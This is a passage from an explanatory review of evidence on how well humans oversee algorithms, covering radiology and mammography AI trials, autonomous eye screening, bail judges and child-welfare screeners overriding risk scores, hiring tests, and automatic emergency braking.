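*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and objects that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. The typical study put people through one session of about 30 cases, without practice, and never told them which answers were right, so they could not discover that the machine was reliable on one sort of case and poor on another. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

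The pairs did slightly better than the stronger partner (by 0.12) when people got this feedback and worse (by 0.17) when they did not, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider in experiments where the AI explained its answers. Those pairs did worse than the stronger partner by 0.31 without feedback and better by 0.30 with it, though only 24 of the 370 results came from experiments with both explanations and feedback. Berger and colleagues infer that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out whether to believe it. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those with feedback may have had easier tasks or keener participants.

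The objection weakens the claim that people cannot add anything to a better machine. It is a weaker defense of human checks as companies run them, because many reviewers get no better feedback than the participants did. For example, an employee who approves an agent's list of files to delete may hear about a bad deletion months later, when someone looks for the file. If she saves a worthless file, she will probably never learn that it was worthless, because nobody complains about a file that is still there. An employer who wanted her to learn would have to audit a sample of the deletions she approved and the ones she blocked, and show her the results.

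### How radiologists misjudge a machine's advice

An experiment with 227 professional radiologists shows how accurate advice can fail to make people more accurate. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave them chest X-rays from 324 past patients and asked for the probability of each of several conditions. The radiologists saw the X-rays alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. One group read every case in all four ways, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget it. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, which was treated as the correct answer.

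The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its prediction moved their estimates about 18% closer to it, but on average their accuracy did not improve, and they took 4% longer. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their average error by 4%. This supports the argument that people hold knowledge the machine lacks. It also means that the radiologists could use new information well when it came from a patient's notes.

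The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but got worse when it was unsure. They also got worse on cases where they had been confident, before seeing the AI's output, that nothing was wrong. About 48% of them did better overall with the AI, and neither experience nor unaided skill reliably predicted which ones.

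Agarwal and colleagues trace the losses to two mistakes, using a model of how a person combines two sources of evidence. It works with odds, the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log(final odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(odds from her own reading)

A perfect reasoner would set both b and d to 1, and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that her own reading did not already contain. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. At a weight of 0.26, evidence that should multiply the odds by 16 multiplies them by only about 2. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

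The radiologists' other mistake was to count the same evidence twice. A radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so they often react to the same shadow. Suppose she notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 30%, and then the AI reports 40%. She may treat the AI's figure as independent evidence and raise her estimate. But if the AI usually gives a much higher score when a patient with a shadow like that has the disease, its 40% is mild evidence against disease, and she should lower her estimate. In the experiment, when the AI put the chance between 20% and 60%, seeing its prediction led radiologists to raise their estimates on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

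Giving the machine too little weight and counting evidence twice call for different remedies. Someone who makes only the first mistake still adjusts her judgment in the right direction, so the machine's advice can't make her worse. If she counts evidence twice, she can move in the wrong direction, and telling her to trust the machine more would enlarge her wrong moves along with her right ones. She would need to learn what the machine's score adds to what she has already seen, which is much harder to teach.

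Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can unlearn these habits, most cases should go either to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction or to the AI alone. The online fact-checking experiment described earlier supported a similar conclusion. In the radiology study, a hypothetical reader who perfectly combined the AI's prediction with the radiologist's own judgment would have scored 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. Keeping the radiologist could therefore have improved on the AI's score, but the radiologists did not achieve that gain in practice.

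The AI in this experiment dates from 2019 and uses only the image. A newer system that also used the clinical notes would probably be more accurate, and it would supply part of what the radiologists contributed.

### Rare targets and unfair recommendations

Most laboratory tasks contain many errors to find, but a person checking a good machine may wait days for one. Experiments on visual search suggest that this difference matters. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed a much larger share of the tools when few images contained one. After many images without a tool, searchers tend to want stronger evidence before reporting one, and they may also stop looking sooner.

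Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found the same effect among radiologists in 2013. They added a set of known cases to ordinary breast-screening work, where cancer is rare, and also had radiologists read those cases in a batch where half the women had cancer. The radiologists missed more of the cancers in the ordinary work. Screening radiologists normally read hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

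The catch rate measured in a laboratory is therefore probably too high to use in the previous section's formula for a machine that seldom errs. The rate of false blocks may also be too high, since a searcher who demands stronger evidence raises fewer false alarms. Planted errors, described earlier as a way to pay reviewers for attention, would also make targets less rare, but they would need to be frequent enough to change what the reviewer expects to see.

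People can also miss errors that no single case reveals. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some used a system designed to be fair, and others used one that discriminated. They followed the discriminatory system about as readily as the fair one, so their oversight did little to correct for the discrimination. Their own biases also affected their decisions.

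One likely reason is that a recruiter who sees a recommendation to reject one woman cannot tell whether the system would have accepted a man with the same record. Comparing many decisions reveals unfair treatment of a group, and a program can do this more easily than someone reading files one at a time. A company could test for discrimination separately and keep its reviewers to catch errors visible in a single file, such as a misread qualification. The experiment is not evidence that the reviewers would have missed such errors.

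### Skill after the machine arrives

Bainbridge worried that people who supervise a machine get too little practice at the work itself, a problem that is easier to illustrate than to measure. *The oversight paradox*, published by the World Economic Forum, gives the example of a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and may lose her feel for what a contract has left out, but it reports no measurements of skill loss.

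A 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues comes closer to such a measurement. Doctors at four centres had begun to use software that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared examinations that the doctors did without the software, before and after the centres introduced it. Within months of its introduction, these experienced doctors were finding adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in a smaller share of the patients they examined without it.

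Nobody assigned the doctors or the periods at random, so something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients or the number of examinations per day. It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or had come to wait for a prompt that did not appear. The result is the same for the patient, but a doctor might recover a lost habit of looking faster than a lost ability.

Software that weakens doctors' unaided detection can still do more good than harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas where randomised trials give the strongest evidence of benefit from AI assistance. The net effect depends on how often doctors work without the software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it raises the detection rate by 4 percentage points when it is on, and that regular use lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off.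 Patients then benefit on average if the software is on in more than 60% of examinations. A hospital with the software in only a few rooms may therefore be worse off than before, while the main risk for a hospital with it in every room is a breakdown.

The same loss weakens a human check even if the software never breaks down, because the reviewer is there to catch what the machine missed. To do that, she has to search the image without its help.

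### Replacing one of two readers

All these experiments kept the person and measured how well she did, but a large Swedish trial of breast screening removed a human step. In many screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. Half the women in the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) had this standard double reading. For the other half, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The software also helped the radiologists look for suspicious areas.

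Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the trial's main outcome for 105,934 women enrolled between April 2021 and December 2022. The outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This is the best available count of what the readers missed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports the number of cancers found at screening and the 44% fall in radiologists' reading workload.

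| Outcome in the MASAI trial | One or two readers with AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

If the workload figure counts readings, a 44% fall means that nearly nine in ten mammograms had one reader instead of two. The trial therefore removed a lot of human checking, and the results did not get worse. The researchers estimated that interval cancers fell by 12%, with an uncertainty range from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. This rules out the increase of more than 20% that the trial was designed to exclude, but it does not establish that interval cancers fell. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and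 fewer large or advanced ones (38 compared with 48), but the researchers present these counts only as description.

Early results had been less conclusive. Among the first 80,033 women, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the AI group had 6.1 cancers per 1,000 and the standard group 5.1, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In both groups, 1.5% of women had false alarms.

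The percentage in the third row of the table is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all cancers found at screening or in the interval before the next one. It therefore rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including those that would never have harmed the woman. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would not have surfaced during the interval. Some would presumably have appeared at a later screening, when they were larger, and others might never have appeared. The expert panel argues that the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited from the earlier diagnosis.

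The MASAI trial also changed two things at once. The software decided how many radiologists would read each image, and it helped them read it. Dropping the second reader may have caused radiologists to miss some cancers, but the software's help may have more than made up for this. If so, a programme that used the software only to reduce the number of readers could miss more cancers than the trial did. No group had one change without the other, so the trial can't separate their effects.

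Norwegian results suggest how many cancers the sorting rule would leave to a single reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied two versions of the software to past mammograms. The older version, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Under the MASAI rule, the other 12.9% would have gone to one radiologist, who might have been less careful after seeing a low score. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of these cancers, so more of them would have gone to two radiologists. But both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so the update would not have flagged more of the cancers that radiologists miss.

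*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another study, ScreenTrustCAD, which added AI without removing any radiologists. Two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result, and the AI read it independently. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the case went to a discussion among the radiologists even when neither of them had flagged it. The three readers together did better than conventional reading. The radiologists' readings stay independent under this arrangement, since they cannot count the AI's evidence twice or wait for its prompt. However, it saves none of their reading time, so a programme short of radiologists may prefer the MASAI design.

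In both studies, radiologists still read every mammogram. In MASAI, the software mostly replaced the second radiologist, whose job was to catch the first one's errors. A second radiologist read the mammogram only when the software rated the risk as high. The trial is strong evidence that an automated check can do much of the second radiologist's work when the first radiologist stays.

### A result before the patient leaves

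Automation has gone further in eye examinations for people with diabetes. Diabetes can damage the retina before the patient notices, so doctors recommend regular examinations, but many patients never make the separate trip to a specialist. With an autonomous system, staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the eyes, and software reports whether the patient needs to see a specialist. No doctor interprets the images first.

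Risa Wolf and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with young people in the United States, published in 2024. One group had the autonomous examination during a visit to their diabetes clinic, and the other received the usual referral to an eye specialist and some education about why it mattered. Far more of the first group completed an examination. Patients the software referred were also much more likely to see a specialist than patients in the other group were.

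A trial in Rwanda, published by Wanjiku Mathenge and colleagues in 2022, came closer to isolating the effect of speed. Some patients got the software's result immediately, while others waited days for a human grader's report. Among patients who needed a referral, those who got the immediate result were more likely to attend the eye clinic.

The advantage in these trials came mostly from removing a wait, and the software did not have to read images better than a specialist. In an invented example, 100 patients have eye disease, but only 30 keep their appointment with a specialist, who recognises 95% of the cases she sees. She finds about 28 cases. Software that recognises only 85% of cases but examines 95 of the patients finds about 81. Even if only 60% of those 81 then see a specialist for treatment, that is about 48 patients.

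A comparison of accuracy on the same set of images would have favoured the specialist and missed all of this. A specialist in the diabetes clinic could also give an immediate result, if there were enough specialists, so the trials are not evidence against human judgement as such. The case for removing the person is strongest where people would often not be examined at all without the machine.

### From images to actions

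Participants in an experiment know that no patient will suffer from their mistakes, so they may take less care than they would at work. Agarwal and colleagues partly tested this by offering some radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference to the results. The participants also performed about as well as the hospital radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays. Low stakes are a more serious problem for experiments that recruit people online to do unfamiliar tasks for small payments. In the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, these workers gained less from AI than other participants did. A bonus also can't reproduce the fear of a lawsuit, and no laboratory experiment has recreated the pressures on judges who use risk scores.

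The tasks differ more from the work of supervising an agent. A radiologist can form her own view of an X-ray and compare it with the machine's, but someone whose agent asks to run a command may have no view of her own. She has to work out what the command would do to files she cannot see, and the agent's description may be her only guide. The radiologists erred mainly by giving the machine too little weight, while she may well give the agent too much. Experiments with agents' permission requests test this directly, so they are a better guide than any X-ray study to how often she would catch a bad request.

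The medical trials also kept people at later steps. When a screening programme recalls a woman because of a suspicious mammogram, doctors take more images and perhaps a tissue sample before anyone operates. When the eye software refers a patient, a specialist examines him before treating him. A false alarm from the machine therefore leads to a visit and some anxious days, but a person corrects it before any treatment.

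Those later steps do not help a patient whom the machine wrongly clears, because nobody looks again until her next examination or first symptom. In MASAI, at least one radiologist also read each scan and could catch disease the software missed. The autonomous eye examination had no such check, so the software's rate of missed disease was the rate for the whole examination.

Unlike in the medical designs, the dangerous error for an agent that deletes files is acting when it shouldn't. A file wrongly deleted without a backup can't be recovered, while an old file wrongly kept can be deleted next month. A company that copied the medical designs by having a person review only what the machine had cleared, or only what it had flagged, would first have to work out which errors someone could still fix later.

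## Court, hiring and child-welfare records of people overriding algorithms

Judges, hiring managers and child-welfare staff often see an algorithm's score or recommendation and can override it. Records of their decisions can help show whether overrides improve results.

### Rules and noise

The argument for following algorithms over human judgment is much older than today's risk scores. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions, such as whether a parolee would reoffend, with predictions from simple formulas. The formulas did as well or better in nearly every study he found. William Grove and colleagues reached a similar result in a 2000 meta-analysis of research in medicine and psychology. Experts clearly beat the formula in only a small minority of studies, and they did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person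 they were assessing.

One advantage of a formula is that it gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree, as when two judges set different bail for the same defendant. Bias is error in a consistent direction. If one measures error by its average square, the two add up:

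average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a formula always puts the risk 3 points too high, while a judge is right on average but is typically 4 points too high or too low. The formula's average squared error is 9 and the judge's is 16, so the formula does better by this measure even though it is never exactly right.

In a famous 2011 study of noise, Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that Israeli parole boards granted fewer requests as a session went on and more again after a meal break, which they attributed to hunger. Critics replied that the order of cases was not random, since prisoners without lawyers tended to come late in a session. If successful requests take longer to hear, a board that avoids starting a long case just before lunch could also produce part of the pattern. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, cites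 better evidence against human judgement from asylum and immigration courts, where judges' decisions differ enormously even though they receive their cases at random.

Meehl also described an exception. A formula may reliably predict that a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. An override can therefore help when a person knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks, but it does harm when she mistakes an ordinary fact for a decisive one.

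### Outcomes that nobody sees

In the United States, bail judges decide whether defendants go free before trial. Researchers can see whether released defendants miss a court date or commit a new offence, but they cannot see what detained defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

This makes it hard to test an algorithm that would have released other people. Assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same criminal record could make the algorithm look safer than it is. For example, a judge may have detained a man because he threatened a witness, but the threat isn't in the data.

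Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) could avoid much of the problem in data from New York City because judges there differed in leniency but received similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved, so they can have the algorithm pick the ten riskiest to detain and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated the results under several assumptions.

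In these simulations, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or reduced detention by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous.

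A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, also outperformed them. It would have copied any consistent prejudice they had, so it probably did better because it left out their inconsistency.

These gains are simulated, and no court has tested them by letting the algorithm decide. In a more cautious 2024 analysis of the same data, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions where they made such mistakes improved the results, but whether replacing all their decisions did so depended on how one weighed crime against detention.

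### Bail judges with a recommendation in hand

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares bail judges who could override an algorithm with the algorithm alone. The judges, in a large mid-Atlantic city, received a report with each defendant's risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

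A judge who overrides may simply want to release more people than the algorithm's designers did. To separate this preference from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

effect of her overrides = misconduct rate among those she released − misconduct rate if she had released the same number in order of risk score

Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. If a judge accepts the algorithm's ranking and only uses a different cutoff, the effect is zero.

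The last term in the formula is subject to the selective-labels problem. For all defendants below a given risk score, Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if the whole group had been released. Many judges already released nearly everyone with a low score, so they did not have to extend the line far.

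On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Under a more cautious method that extrapolated less, the share was at least 87%.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released people at random, but this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among people the judges released, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. That gap is only slightly larger than the standard error of the estimate.

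The researchers point out that the city could therefore lower its misconduct rate per released defendant by releasing everyone. Total misconduct would still rise. The judges released 83% of defendants, and about 13 of every 100 defendants committed misconduct. Releasing everyone would raise that to nearly 15, but 17 more of every 100 would stay out of jail before trial. Whether that reduces harm depends on how one weighs a stay in jail against a missed hearing or a new offence.

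The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used, but they used other facts differently. The weaker judges gave weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After police arrested a released defendant for serious violence, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain other defendants who were low-risk, with no detectable effect on misconduct. In a survey, they ranked demographic factors such as race as more important than the better judges did. The better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances.

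The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the better ones reliably, which makes it hard to let only those judges override the algorithm. Experience and political party do not help identify them, though former police officers were less likely to be among them. Past results were a useful guide. On average, a judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases did about 0.7 points worse in the second half, so a court that tracked results for years might learn whose overrides to trust.

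These judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. A judge who questioned defendants at length might discover more of the rare, decisive facts that an algorithm doesn't take into account, but might also form more misleading impressions, as the experts who conducted interviews in Grove's studies seem to have done.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

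In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and they counted it as an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available.

Among managers with similar applicants, those who made the most exceptions did worse, and the people they hired left sooner. If they had made exceptions because they knew something useful, they should have done at least as well as the other managers. Managers were not randomly assigned to workplaces, so some of the difference may come from the workplaces. Still, the pattern matches the bail study, in which the typical override also made outcomes worse.

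### Screeners who noticed wrong scores

Human checks look better in child-welfare records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners on the county's hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, which predicts whether the authorities will later place the child outside the home or receive another report about them. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, a screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

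After the county introduced the tool, it discovered that a fault had made some database queries return zero when records existed, so some screeners had seen wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

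The screeners could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the records that the tool was supposed to count. A screener who finds several earlier reports on a family has good reason to doubt a low score.

The study shows that screeners provided some protection against a fault that the tool's operators had not yet found. Most of the errors were small, however, and the study treats the recalculated score as the right answer, so it doesn't show that screeners can improve on a tool that works properly. An automated check that compared the tool's inputs with the stored records could also have caught the fault, but someone would have had to think of building it.

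People may also correct errors in one direction more than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. In violent crime cases, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were too lenient but discounted those that were too harsh.

### The racial gap in Allegheny County

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues found that screeners' decisions in the same county had a smaller racial gap than they would have had if staff had followed the score every time. After the county sent corrected data, the researchers repeated the analysis and reported the new figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

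| Share of reported children whom the county investigates | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The simulated rule investigates every child the tool rates high-risk. That is 58% of all the children, more than the screeners investigated. The extra gap would not disappear under a stricter rule that investigated only the cases where the tool makes investigation the default. That rule would cover 26% of children, and the gap would still be nearly 12 points.

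The last two rows of the table are almost the same. The screeners kept the tool from widening the gap, but the county's decisions were hardly more equal with the tool than without it.

A smaller gap does not necessarily mean less harm, because an unnecessary investigation can frighten a family and a missed one can leave a child in danger. Weighing these harms requires knowing whether the screeners' judgments or the score were the better guide to risk, and the evidence on that is fragile. In the first analysis, the score alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the screeners, but with the corrected data the screeners were more accurate by 2 points. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

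A later field experiment compared child-protection workers who had an algorithm's information with workers who did not. *Better Together?* (2025) estimates that the tool reduced investigations of Black children by 13 percentage points, although this figure is imprecise. Among children at similar risk, the tool may have eliminated the racial gap. This suggests that an algorithm's advice can make people's decisions more equal, even in a field where using the score alone might make decisions less equal.

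### Overrides that widened the gap in court

Research on courts often finds the opposite of the Allegheny result. Albright (2023) found that in Kentucky bail decisions, lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because judges followed the recommendations unevenly. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise work that attributes a similar increase to judges in whiter counties following the tool more, and to judges overriding low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that when judges departed from a sentencing tool's advice, Black people tended to receive longer sentences.

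The two sets of findings are compatible, partly because the studies measure different gaps. The court studies mostly compare people with the same score. Following the score exactly would mean treating those people the same, so any gap comes from the judges. The Allegheny study compares all Black children with all white children, two groups whose average scores differ. Screeners can narrow that gap only by overriding the score more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for the other. A court that wanted equal treatment at equal scores would therefore have reason to limit overrides, while an agency that distrusted the scores would have reason to keep them.

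### A field trial that found no effect

Most of this research relies on observational records. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of risk scores in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial risk score, in only some of the cases. They followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but the rates of wrongly lenient and wrongly harsh decisions did not differ significantly between cases with the score and cases without it.

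The trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The main outcomes occurred in about 30% of cases, so with two equal groups the margin of error on a difference would be roughly plus or minus 4 percentage points. The average loss from overrides in the mid-Atlantic city was smaller than that, at 2.4 points.

Using the method described earlier, Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated from this trial that following the score alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did. The tools and tests differed from those behind the finding that algorithms beat most judges, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. In the mid-Atlantic study, the researchers moved the algorithm's cutoff to match each judge's release rate, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the trial's recommendations unchanged. If a score ranks people well but its designers set the cutoff too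 low, a court can correct the cutoff without having a judge review every case.

### Which overrides help

Having information the algorithm lacks does not by itself make people's overrides better. The better and weaker bail judges had the same reports and overrode at similar rates, but only the better ones gained from the extra facts. In Allegheny County, the extra facts bore directly on whether the score was right. Nobody can verify a judge's feeling that a defendant seems dangerous, but a screener who sees that the tool has missed a record can point to the record, and a supervisor can verify it before approving the override.

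This suggests that an agency could allow overrides freely when the person can identify a wrong or missing input, and ask for more justification when she only weighs the algorithm's inputs differently. None of these studies tested such a rule.

Feedback probably matters too, as it seemed to in the experiments described earlier. Bail judges face the same selective-labels problem as researchers, because they never learn whether someone they detained would have behaved well. In laboratory studies where people predicted reoffending, those who immediately learned whether each prediction was right did considerably better than those who did not. The court records don't compare judges who received different amounts of feedback, so its effect on them is a plausible inference.

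Public pressure doesn't seem to be a good substitute. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon went back to their usual habits.

Fear of blame can also explain why a recommendation changes decisions without adding any information. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an account of the Kentucky research, reports that recommendations affected bail even when the underlying predictions stayed the same. Albright estimates that lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. She suggests that a judge who releases someone on a tool's advice has less to fear if the release goes wrong. Removing the recommendation but keeping the score could therefore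 lead the same judges to make harsher decisions.

### Better at predicting what?

Most of these studies count a decision as "better" if it predicts a single outcome more accurately. But a judge might release a woman with a somewhat higher risk of misconduct because she looks after three small children. If researchers count only misconduct, releasing her looks like a mistake, even if it reduces total harm.

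The objection is weakest in bail cases like those in the mid-Atlantic city, where the law tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also repeated their analysis separately for missed court dates, new offences and violent offences. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to beat it on racial fairness, so the others do not seem to have sacrificed accuracy for fairness. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that their simulated gains remained when they accounted for judges' possible concern for defendants' jobs and marriages.

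This is a good reply to the claim that the judges were pursuing some other legitimate aim. It doesn't show that the law's aim covers all the harm. Comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate keeps the number of people in jail equal, but it counts every detention as equally bad, whether the person loses a job and a home or very little. Arrests are also an imperfect record of crime, because many offences never reach the police and some areas have more police than others. Missed court dates are easier to record accurately, and the judges did worse on those too.

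The reply is weaker in other fields. A sentencing judge may legitimately consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. A manager might accept a more productive worker who stays for less time, although Hoffman and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their result.

The problem is most serious in child welfare. The Allegheny tool predicts events over the following months, while the caller may be describing a child in immediate danger. Stapleton and colleagues found that the screeners did not share the definition of an accurate decision built into the tool. The screening decision can also change the outcome that researchers use to judge it. An investigation can lead to a child's removal from home, so investigating a child with a high score makes the score more likely to appear correct.

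## Crash records of automatic braking, supervised driving and driverless cars

A serious car crash leaves a police report whether a person or a computer was driving, whereas nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers can also compare cars that give the driver different roles. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) acts when the driver has not reacted in time, partial automation steers and brakes continuously while the driver supervises, and a driverless car has nobody at the wheel.

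### A second and a half

An AEB system uses radar, a camera or both to track what is ahead. From the gap and the speed at which it is shrinking, a computer estimates how long the driver has:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

A car travelling at 50 km/h, 25 metres behind one travelling at 30 km/h, will hit it in about 4.5 seconds if neither changes speed. If the car in front has stopped, the time is 1.8 seconds. When the time gets short, an automatic braking system warns the driver with a sound or a light. If she brakes too gently, many systems add force. If she does nothing, the system brakes without her consent, although she can usually cancel the braking by steering or pressing the accelerator.

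A common estimate is that a driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice a hazard and start braking. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 21 metres in that time. Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, then takes another 14 metres. If a stationary car is 25 metres ahead, the driver starts braking with only 4 metres left and hits it at about 42 km/h. A system that reacts in 0.3 seconds stops with 7 metres to spare, but it would lose nearly all of this advantage if it had to wait for the driver's approval.

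Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a machine check on a human driver, whereas in most of the earlier examples a person checks a machine's work. AEB removes the driver only from the decision to brake just before a crash.

### Warning the driver or braking for her

Comparing cars that only warn the driver with cars that also brake automatically comes close to isolating the effect of the system acting directly. In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, Cicchino (2017) used police reports from 22 US states for 2010–2014 to compare crash rates per insured vehicle year between cars with an optional system and cars of the same model without it. Cicchino works for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers.

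Cicchino found that cars with only a collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than cars with neither a warning nor automatic braking, and cars with both did so 50% less often. For every 100 such crashes without either system, there would be 73 with the warning alone and 50 with both, so adding braking prevented nearly a third of the remaining crashes. A third system worked only at speeds up to 19 mph and braked without first giving the driver a warning to respond to. It reduced these crashes by 43%.

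Some of the gap between the warning-only cars and the braking cars may reflect the cars or their buyers, because the two groups came partly from different manufacturers. People who pay extra for a safety system may also drive more carefully. An earlier release of the results, IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes*, adjusted for driver characteristics and where owners kept their cars. It reported reductions of 23% for the warning alone and 39% for warning with braking.

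The estimates for injuries vary more. The Day's *Front crash prevention cuts down on rear-ending accidents, IIHS finds* reported that the warning alone reduced rear-end crashes with injuries by 6%, which was not statistically significant. In the 2017 paper, the reduction was 20%, compared with 45% for the low-speed braking system. Automatic braking did better in both versions, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Cicchino told the newspaper that automatic braking can prevent injuries even when it doesn't prevent the crash, by lowering the speed of impact.

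Large trucks are an exception. Eric Teoh of IIHS studied about 2,000 crashes over more than 2 billion miles of driving between 2017 and 2019, according to Bulk Transporter. He found that warnings and automatic braking had similar benefits in rear-end crashes. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* calls this unexpected and suggests that differences between truck and car drivers, or between the systems each trucking company used, might explain it. If professional drivers respond to warnings more reliably than car drivers, taking the braking decision away from them has less benefit.

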